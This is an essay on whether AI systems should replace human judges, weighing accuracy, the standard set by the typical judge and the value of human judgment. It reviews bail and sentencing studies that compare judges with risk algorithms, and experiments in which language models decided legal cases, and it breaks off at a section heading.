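# Three grounds for keeping human judges: accuracy, the typical judge, and the value of human judgment

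## What a commitment to human judges claims

A judge is a person whom the state authorises to decide legal disputes and whose decisions others must obey. Humans have always done this work, mostly because nobody else could. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can now read a case file and draft a judgment, and in some experiments on questions of law they have matched or beaten sitting judges. So there is now a choice between human judges and AI judges. An AI judge is an AI system whose output is the decision, with no human deciding the case afresh. A commitment to human judges is the view that humans ought to decide court cases. This is a claim about what should happen, so the fact that humans decide nearly all cases today does little to support it.

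A tenant is three months behind with the rent, and her landlord wants to evict her. She says that the heating broke in November, that she told the landlord twice, and that she spent part of the rent on electric heaters. A human judge reads the papers, listens to both sides for forty minutes and orders her to leave in six weeks. If an AI judge with the same papers and testimony gave the same order and the same written reasons, line for line, what, if anything, would the tenant have lost?

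She came to court about her home and loses it either way, so perhaps nothing is missing. Many people will still feel that something is, though it is surprisingly hard to say what.

The example fixes the result in advance to remove any worry about mistakes, so anyone who still sees a loss must be concerned with something other than this tenant's result. But many people who want human judges are worried about mistakes, and a single matched pair can't address that worry. They need to compare how often a human judge and an AI system reach the right decision across the same thousand evictions.

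Reaching "the right decision" involves several kinds of work. In the tenant's case, the judge has to find facts, such as whether the heating really failed and whether her messages reached the landlord. The judge also has to interpret the law, for example by deciding whether a duty to keep a home "in repair" extends to a boiler that works on some days. The judge then has to apply the law, deducting the cost of the heaters from the arrears if the law permits that. If the law lets a court delay an eviction for hardship without specifying how long a delay a given hardship justifies, the judge has discretion over the date. Finally, the judge has to give reasons, which the tenant can read and an appeal court can find fault with.

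A system could do one of these very well and another badly. A computer can easily add up arrears, but telling whether a frightened witness is lying is hard for everybody, including judges. The arrears also have a correct total that anyone could check afterwards, whereas there is no known correct answer against which to check a choice of six weeks over eight.

### Replacement and assistance

Much of what courts are now adopting is assisted judging, in which a human judge decides after seeing an AI system's recommendation or draft.

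In July 2026 Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department announced an AI platform for the whole judicial workflow, to be introduced in phases over 18 months. The department promised "full human supervision and validation" (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026*, 2026). The first phase went live in September. According to Aletihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026), it includes a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and the criminal courts. The assistant analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, with citations to statutes and earlier rulings. The recommendation is not binding, and the human official makes the final decision.

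How much human judging remains in such a court depends on how the judge uses the draft. A judge who reads the file and forms a view before comparing it with the draft still decides the case, with the draft as an aid. But if the judge receives forty drafts a day and just signs them, the decision has been handed over, even if the rules still assign it to the judge. The department's assurance that the recommendations will not affect a judge's independence is a prediction about psychology, and it could prove wrong even if it is written into the rules.

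The same department also plans to automate some simpler tasks fully. In June 2026 it reviewed projects in which software would process court and enforcement requests automatically and cancel the restrictions on a debtor's file once the debtor pays, as Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) reported. It is hard to see why anyone should object to software cancelling the restrictions, at least, since that depends only on whether the money has arrived. So a sensible commitment to human judges has to be about cases that require judgment, and it must allow some legal consequences to follow without human involvement.

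European law draws a similar line. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk those systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Suppliers of such systems have duties of risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, and states that the final decision must remain a human activity, but a preamble only guides the reading of a law and creates no duties of its own. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

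Both regimes keep a human at the end of the process, with little explanation of why. The reason is easier to look for by considering AI that replaces judges than AI that assists them. If there is a good reason not to replace judges, it should also indicate how much of the decision a human must make in a court that uses AI assistance.

### What kind of reason

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, wrote in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that AI is valuable for getting through masses of material, for instance in complex fraud cases, but should never displace the judge. He called judging "an inherently human business". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he argued that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", that judging depends on impressions and on moral and emotional responses as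 well as logic, and that people will accept an adverse decision less readily when it seems to come from a machine.

These reasons are of different kinds. Something has instrumental value because of its results, and non-instrumental value apart from them. Sumption's point about acceptance is instrumental. A tenant who accepts the ruling leaves without bailiffs having to come, and a legal system benefits greatly when the public generally accepts its rulings. The point is also a forecast about attitudes, which can change and probably vary with the stakes. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, cites research in which people rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but is quite willing to have a "judge-bot" rule immediately on a traffic ticket. Lat suggests that courts try AI judges in minor cases where all parties consent, with a right of appeal to a human.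 One writer's view of a traffic ticket is weak evidence about public attitudes, and a traffic fine is also much less serious than losing a home.

Empathy is harder to classify because it could matter for either of two reasons. Perhaps an empathetic judge notices things that a cold one misses, such as that the tenant bought the heaters because a child was ill. Then empathy's value is instrumental, and a system that picked up the same fact in another way would do just as well. Or perhaps the tenant is owed a decision by someone who can feel what an eviction is. In that case, no improvement in results makes up for a lack of empathy. Sumption's remarks, quoted in Scottish Legal News, fit either reading.

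In the *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts of the United States Supreme Court predicted that "human judges will be around for a while", which Howe highlights as the central forecast in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*. Howe also notes that Roberts expects AI to significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts. Predicting that human judges will remain is not the same as being committed to keeping them, but Roberts also gave a reason why machines cannot fully replace the key actors in court. In a passage reproduced by the courtroom-recording company For The Record, he wrote that judges have to measure such things as the sincerity of a defendant's statement before sentencing, where "Much can turn on a shaking hand, a quivering voice".

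That reason is about perception, and it depends on the state of the technology. A camera can register a shaking hand, and researchers could test whether a model can read sincerity from it. They could also test whether judges can. If machines turned out to be better at it, the same passage would support using AI at sentencing. Roberts seems to allow for this with "for a while", as does Lat with the "(Yet)" in the title.

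It is tempting to run the two distinctions together and assume that instrumental reasons fade as AI improves while non-instrumental ones last for ever. They come apart in both directions. People might go on refusing machine rulings however good the rulings became, and then an instrumental reason would outlive any amount of progress. In the other direction, consider a remark by Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, at an event Lat describes. Pasquale said that AI tools produce work that resembles the result of reasoning without doing any reasoning, and that they can't appreciate the gravity of a sentencing. Suppose a defendant is owed a judge who appreciates it, whatever sentence follows. The reason is then non-instrumental, and it would still lapse on the day somebody built a system that did appreciate it. (Whether anyone could tell that the day had come is another matter.)

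### Three grounds and one test

Most of the case for human judges rests on some mixture of three grounds:

1. Accuracy: humans will go on deciding some cases better than AI systems do.
2. The typical judge: the median judge, the one in the middle when judges are ranked by some measure of performance, decides soundly enough to set the standard for the job.
3. The value of human judgment: a decision by a human has value whatever the outcome.

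The same test applies to each. Hold the ground fixed, let AI performance rise, and see whether the reason still supports keeping human judges.

Suppose instead that the two judges in the tenant's case differ. The landlord's notice was a day short, which makes it void, and the AI judge caught this but the human judge missed it. Suppose also that in a thousand evictions with this sort of flaw, AI judges catch all of them and human judges catch nine hundred. A hundred tenants would then lose their homes unlawfully because human judges decided their cases.

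A defender of human judges on grounds of accuracy has to find other cases in which humans still come out ahead, and has to recognise them before judgment, since a court must assign the case to somebody. A defender of the typical judge has a standard that stays where it was while the AI sails past it, and owes the hundred tenants an explanation of why the difference doesn't matter. The value of human judgment doesn't shrink as the AI improves, at least not in any obvious way. But the hundred tenants are now its price, and the price can rise. (Some would decline to pay anything under this heading: Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has argued against a right to a human decision.)

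The test doesn't cover who controls a system, which can get better at law and remain under the control of whoever built it. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who spoke at the same event as Pasquale, said that not all developers are conscientious about building human values into their tools, and warned of "model drift", in which a model moves away from what its designers intended. Higher scores on legal tasks don't resolve that worry and might make it worse, since people check a system less once it is usually right.

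### How much the capability premise assumes

The capability premise is that AI systems will keep improving at the tasks judges perform. If one accepts it, rising AI performance is a realistic prospect. The evidence from late 2026 looks contradictory at first.

AI has proved major open theorems. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped solve long-unsolved mathematical problems and scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

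Evidence on the other side comes from a test of ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, none of which met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

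Both sets of results can be true because the tasks differ. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks tend to contain work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools on problems that nobody has tidied up beforehand. Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning that it is very strong in some areas and weak in others, with an irregular boundary between them.

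AI's scores in Epoch's tests are also rising. In February, one of Epoch's researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his own tasks to AI. It failed every one, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, Hong and colleagues put the leading models at 65%. A month later Fable 5.2 reached about 82%, if Epoch kept its tasks and grading roughly the same between the two rounds. The capability premise is about where AI is heading, so failing scores that rise this fast are poor evidence against it. The failures do count against the idea that a system able to prove a famous theorem must already be able to run a courtroom.

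Judging involves both kinds of work. Checking whether the landlord's notice was a day short is close to mathematics, because anyone can verify the answer once somebody has thought to ask. Deciding which of forty documents matters, or how many weeks a tenant should get because a child is sick, is closer to the tasks on which Epoch's models fell short. Progress on this second kind may well be slower, because developers have no answer key to train against. It will also be harder to recognise, because the people grading it will disagree, as judges do.

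## Humans and algorithms on bail and sentencing

Bail is one of the few judicial decisions whose accuracy can be partly checked. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum that the defendant has to deposit before going home. Guilt and punishment are decided later, so the judge only has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit another crime. Within some months the court learns whether the prediction was right, at least for the defendants it released.

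Bail is a good place to look for evidence on whether humans decide some cases better than machines do. Researchers began studying this question well before people considered asking language models for judgments. The machines in their studies are mostly risk assessment tools, formulas that turn a few facts about a defendant into a score.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, set out a simple model of the comparison. Call the outcome Y: the defendant misses court, say, or doesn't. An algorithm predicts Y from X, the facts on record, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge has X too, but also has U, facts that never reach the database, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. The judge's prediction also picks up noise, written ε, which covers tiredness and anything else that sways the judge while having little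 to do with Y. In symbols:

algorithm's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here f and g are the two ways of turning information into a forecast.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that both handle X equally well. A defendant's true risk is aX + bU, where U has nothing to do with X. The algorithm predicts aX, and the judge predicts aX + bU + ε. The algorithm's error is then bU, the part it has no data on, while the judge's error is ε. If U and ε both average zero, the judge has the smaller average squared error exactly when

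Var(ε) < b² × Var(U),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. A judge who learns a great deal in the courtroom can still lose to a crude score by being erratic, and one who learns only a little can win by being steady. (Real judges may also handle X badly, in which case they are behind before U comes into it.)

The same cue can be U or noise, and either feels like insight to the judge. The shaking hand that Chief Justice Roberts mentioned is U if it distinguishes sincere defendants from insincere ones, and noise if it only distinguishes nervous people from calm ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count demeanour as noise.

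### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

Nobody finds out what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 8 miss court. If the judge picked the other 20 at random, about 2 of them would have missed court too, and an algorithm that released everybody would have led to about 10 missed court dates. But if the judge jailed those 20 because of signs in the courtroom that they planned to flee, perhaps 15 would have missed court, for a total of about 23. The recorded data would be the same in both cases. Researchers call this the selective-label problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or "label".

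The other obstacle is that a judge may want something besides a good forecast. Suppose a judge releases a woman with a 40% risk of missing court and jails a man with a 30% risk. The judge knows the risks but releases the woman because she has a three-week-old baby and jailing her seems likely to do more harm. A comparison that counts only missed court dates would score this as a mistake. This is the omitted-payoff problem, because the score omits part of the payoff, which is economists' term for whatever a decision-maker values.

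### Bail in New York

The best-known attempt to get round both obstacles is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared an algorithm with judges who sat in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues explain that they chose bail because the judge's legal task is narrow. New York law let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, which left less room for other aims. Using the records of 758,027 defendants, they built a model out of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Age was the only demographic fact the model used.

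The model predicted a 62.6% risk for the most dangerous 1% of defendants, and the judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it, so these figures alone don't show that they forecast badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. A defendant's judge depended on who was working that day, so both groups saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had detained the riskiest remaining defendants first, all their extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest were spread across the whole range of risk. The extra detention reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining defendants in order of predicted risk would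 have achieved the same reduction with a 2.8-point increase in detention instead of 6.6.

This comparison largely avoids the selective-label problem, because it only involves jailing people whom lenient judges had released, and their outcomes are known. The famous figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks everyone and also frees people whom the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own jailing rate, failure to appear in court, which the New York figures count as "crime", fell by up to 24.7%. At the judges' own rate of failure to appear, jailing fell by up to 41.9%. Both figures depend on judges following the algorithm every time. They also depend on U not mattering much, although the results stayed qualitatively similar when the researchers gave U a much larger role.

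Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from X alone, then released defendants in the order its predictions gave. The model used the recorded facts as the judges typically did, but lacked everything else they saw in court. If U had helped the judges more than noise hurt them, they should have done better than this model, but the model did better by a wide margin.

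A defender of the judges can still reply that they had other aims, whatever the law required. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test that largely allows for this. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain how the test works on the 25 busiest judges in the same New York data, who together heard 243,118 cases.

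The test allows that a judge may treat some groups differently, for instance by going easier on the young. Within a group, a judge who forecasts accurately should release the safer people and jail the riskier ones, however much risk the judge will accept. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore sort each group into ten bands of predicted risk. They know how often released people in each band failed to appear, and they use the results of more lenient judges to set an upper limit on how often the jailed people could have failed to appear. If released people in one band failed to appear more often than the upper limit for jailed people in another, the judge has ranked defendants wrongly, and private information cannot explain the error.

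At least 20% of the judges, or five of the 25, failed. They typically treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The true share may be higher, because some judges who passed may forecast badly without leaving enough evidence to show it. The estimate also assumes that unrecorded facts affect only a judge's forecast, not what the judge wants. The case of the woman with the baby could violate that assumption if the data don't mention the baby.

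Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The results were at least as good as before across a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results of replacing every judge were less clear because they depended on which view one took. So even this evidence, which is unfavorable to judges, supports replacing some of them more strongly than replacing all of them.

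### Judges who override the score

New York's judges never saw the algorithm that researchers later compared them with, but judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw a risk score and a recommendation, which they could override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 of these judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

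Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who frees 80% of defendants is compared with a rule that frees the 80% with the lowest scores, so leniency alone doesn't count against a judge. To deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, they took the defendants below a given score and plotted the judges' release rates against misconduct among the people released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. Without some such method, assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant shows only that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is between 0% and 98%.

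Using this method, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Those six or so judges are the best evidence on bail for the accuracy ground. They overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. They also had similar politics and years on the bench, although a much smaller share had worked in law enforcement. When Angelova and colleagues modelled each judge's decisions from the recorded facts, the better judges did better than the models of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. So U outweighed noise only for the better judges.

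Some of the noise arose because the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs in the defendant's file. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic facts as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, which seems fair given how few judges were in the better group.

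The better judges seem to have got the information that the algorithm lacked mostly from written reports. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge rarely asked the defendant anything. The report contained a description of the charges, notes on the defendant's housing and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer, none of which went into the algorithm's score. The best judges outperformed the algorithm by reading material it could not use, an advantage that is hard to keep once machines can read such material too.

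A court that hopes to keep human judges for their good overrides also faces a practical problem. An estimated 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but the figures for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show reliably which ones do.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All these results rely on estimates of what jailed people would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) instead analysed 1,891 first arrests from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores a defendant on nine factors drawn from age and criminal history. Another formula turned the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature.

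Randomisation makes it possible to tell whether judges make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it, even though some outcomes are missing. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves, which the court sees, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved, which it doesn't. The number of harmless people facing cash bail equals the number of harmless people overall minus the number of harmless people released. The overall number is unknown, but it should be the same in both halves of the experiment because the split was random, so it cancels out when one half's errors are subtracted from the other's. The total number of mistakes remains unknown.

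In a trial of an algorithm that makes bail recommendations, seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Judges agreed with it in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% when they had it, and their error rate stayed about the same. The algorithm alone did worse than the judges. It would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often, and its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the outcome was new violent crime. These are interim data covering around 40% of the cases in the trial.

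Differences in the tools and the comparisons help explain why judges did worse than a score in the mid-Atlantic city but better than one in Dane County, Wisconsin. The mid-Atlantic city built its own tool from local data, and it predicted misconduct nearly as well as the kind of model Kleinberg and colleagues used. Angelova and colleagues also held the release rate fixed, whereas the Wisconsin trial tested a recommendation with a severe cutoff built in. Among the cases that judges decided unaided, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judges imposed it on 25%. A score can rank people in roughly the right order and still give bad advice if the cutoff is in the wrong place, which may explain much of the tool's poor performance in Dane County.

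Where the line belongs depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis of the same trial, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risk is high enough. They add that judges weigh that risk alongside other concerns. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges with the tool under different weightings of the errors and found none that favoured the tool. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judges only if a needless demand for cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours them even if a needless demand counts only about a third as much as a crime.

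### Risk scores and language models

Most of the tools in these studies are too simple to represent AI in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that courts mainly use old-fashioned statistical formulas, and the only advanced machine-learning system they could identify in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Reviews of pretrial tools report accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Roughly, if one defendant will go on to misbehave and another won't, the tool gives the first a higher risk score about two times in three.

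A more sophisticated formula can improve on this a little. Kleinberg and colleagues got gains about 25% larger from decision trees than from ordinary regression. But any formula gives identical scores to two people with identical entries in the database, so extra intelligence can improve predictions from the same data only up to a limit.

For the same reason, one result from Wisconsin is weak evidence about language models in late 2026. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the dozen facts that the risk tool used and had it choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. But it had no police report or transcript, and a language model's advantage over a formula ought to come from reading such documents.

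How much is there in such documents that a database lacks? Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, offer a clue from Harris County, Texas. They fitted small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age and previous warrants, to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates. They first set aside the decisions that no good tree could reproduce, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. For 17 of the magistrates, trees at most five questions deep then matched at least 85% of the decisions. (This sounds more mechanical than it is. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule of always refusing would look impressive too.)

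Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and arrest forms for a sample of the decisions that didn't fit. Each was explained by an error in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. The researchers had no data on what the defendants did next, so nobody can tell whether those details were U or noise. Either way, the magistrates were reacting to things that somebody had said or written down.

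The capability premise matters here because, in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, better language models move facts from U to X. A system that reads the whole file and the transcript has much of the information the best mid-Atlantic judges had, leaving the human only what no document, microphone or camera picks up. That may be quite small in a five-minute video hearing and larger in a three-week trial. The extra information could also make the system worse, since some of it will be irrelevant and may add noise to its decisions. None of these studies compared a judge with a language model given the full file, so how this would turn out is an open question.

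### Sentencing, where prediction is only part of the job

A judge's sentence mostly can't be checked against a known right answer. The risk of another offence is one reason for a longer sentence, but deterrence, retribution and remorse also count, and the data measure none of them. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided sentencing for this reason. They warn that a tool could predict reoffending better than judges do without showing that the judges' sentences were wrong or how to improve them.

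In 2003, Virginia gave judges a risk score meant to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) estimates that following the tool every time would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate is tentative because it gives imprisoned people the reoffending rate of released people with the same score, which assumes U away. Such an outcome would be worse than the judges' decisions if measured by reoffending alone, but a success by the legislature's goal of having fewer low-risk people in prison.

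The Virginia judges often departed from the tool's advice. Defendants who were young, married or employed tended to get more lenient sentences. A judge who is lenient with a nineteen-year-old may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and thought the defendant less to blame because of his age. We can't tell which from the sentence alone. Black defendants got longer sentences than the tool advised. No legitimate aim of sentencing explains that, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that it may reflect bias against an out-group.

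Even Y is not fully reliable, because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on where the police spend their time. A system that predicted arrests perfectly would therefore be partly predicting what the police do. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure, which is one reason to trust the bail studies more than studies of reoffending.

Most of the questions a judge decides have no later outcome against which to check the answer. In the tenant's case, a court could reasonably want a forecast of whether she would catch up on the rent, and it could check that forecast a year later. But nothing that happens in that year will show whether a boiler that works only on some days breaches the duty to keep a home in repair.

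## Humans and AI on questions of law

When two judges disagree about the tenant's boiler, later events may never show which of them was right. So anyone comparing the accuracy of humans and machines on questions of law first has to define accuracy.

Researchers have three main substitutes for measuring correctness directly. They can set a problem that has a clear rule and count how often humans and AI follow it, ask experts which of a set of unlabelled answers are better, or follow decisions to the appeal court and count how many it upholds. A judge could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

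Accuracy can be disputed even when the task is to follow a clear rule, as baseball shows. Baseball has a radar system that calls balls and strikes. Hasday (2025) notes in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that even the system's critics accept that it is more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of calls wrong. But the rulebook's strike zone is three-dimensional, and a pitch that just clips the bottom of its front edge is arguably a strike. Umpires usually call that pitch a ball, as players and fans expect. Whether that call is a mistake depends on whether the standard is the rulebook or the game as people play it.

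Legal scholars have long disagreed about how judges decide cases. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, whatever one thinks of the result. Realism is the view that fairness, sympathy, policy and ideology also influence judges, and the term can also refer to deciding cases that way. Many realists add that these influences often improve the law.

### The war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 American federal judges an appeal that closely followed a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes because he had supported the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. The judges read the statute, the briefs, the agreed facts,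 the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and had to decide within an hour.

The researchers varied the earlier decision judges received and the defendant. Some judges received a decision holding that "specific direction" was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversing. Either decision was persuasive rather than binding, so a formalist would usually follow it but didn't have to. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. A formalist should ignore the difference between the defendants.

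The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, though no judge mentioned it in the written reasons. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more. When Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, the students followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, running each of the four versions 25 times. The approximate percentages below are derived from the differences they report between groups.

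| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges upholding conviction | Students upholding | GPT-4o upholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Defiant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Defiant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent formalist, more like the students than the judges. Most of the evidence for that conclusion is in the top row. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sorry, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most judges overturned it. However, only about ten judges saw that version, and in the other three versions the judges' decisions were fairly close to GPT-4o's.

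GPT-4o was also only partly formalist. It upheld about three in four convictions even when the precedent pointed towards reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned from its training texts that appeal courts usually affirm. When they repeated the 100 runs later with the same settings, 24 came out differently. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it pointed towards upholding. Neither formalism nor realism explains that result, which may just be due to the small sample.

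Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide a case the way human judges do. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. It could predict that fictional judges with different philosophies would disagree about the case, but when told to adopt those philosophies itself, it upheld Horvat's conviction under every one. As a "realist", it only added policy arguments for the rule it was already applying. The defendant's character did matter when they asked it to review the trial court as a legal scholar, but by their description the effect ran against the remorseful defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

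Newer models differed more from the judges. Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rate of upholding differed from the judges' by an average of 21 percentage points, while the gap for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 60. Gemini's gap from the students was 33 points, roughly what one would expect from a model that always followed the precedent, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. Some models were less indifferent to the defendant. Half of the runs in which a model read the full documents showed some effect of sympathy, including one in which remorse made the outcome worse for the defendant.

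### The car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a much more ordinary case than war crimes. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

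Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, where a rule requires them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard requires them to apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. In every version the friends both lived in one of two states, Kansas or Nebraska, and crashed in the other. The researchers also varied which friend was more likeable, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This time sympathy had no detectable effect, but the law had little effect either.

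Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, running each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs. The judges had followed it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. (GPT-5 doesn't seem to have recognised the study. Asked where the materials came from, it several times credited them, confidently and wrongly, to the law professor Cass Sunstein.)

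"Following the law" here means giving the answer that the experiment's design fixed in advance. In Wyoming, that answer is the law of the accident state, which follows directly from the rule. In South Dakota, it is the law of the state where both friends lived, which takes some interpretation to reach. The standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which courts consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. The file contained two decisions in which South Dakota's highest court had chosen the shared home state, but Posner and Saran doubt that courts must do so and are "not sure" that judges who chose the accident state were wrong.

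That doubt affects most of the human data, because 48 of the 61 judges had the South Dakota standard, where the correct answer is in dispute. Of those 48, 22 reached the intended answer, compared with 10 of the 13 who had the Wyoming rule. The judges' overall score of 52% therefore mostly reflects how they handled the disputed cases. Giving the two states equal weight raises it to about 61%, still far below GPT-5's score.

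Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but the other models did less well. GPT-4o scored 90%, and two models scored 50%. One of those, GPT-4.1, was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always picked the shared home state. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the standard alone by following that habit. GPT-5 got both halves right, which rules out this explanation for its score. But 200 runs of one model are not equivalent to decisions by 200 judges. They show that GPT-5 is consistent on this problem, but not how it would do on another. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

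### Mistakes or good judgment

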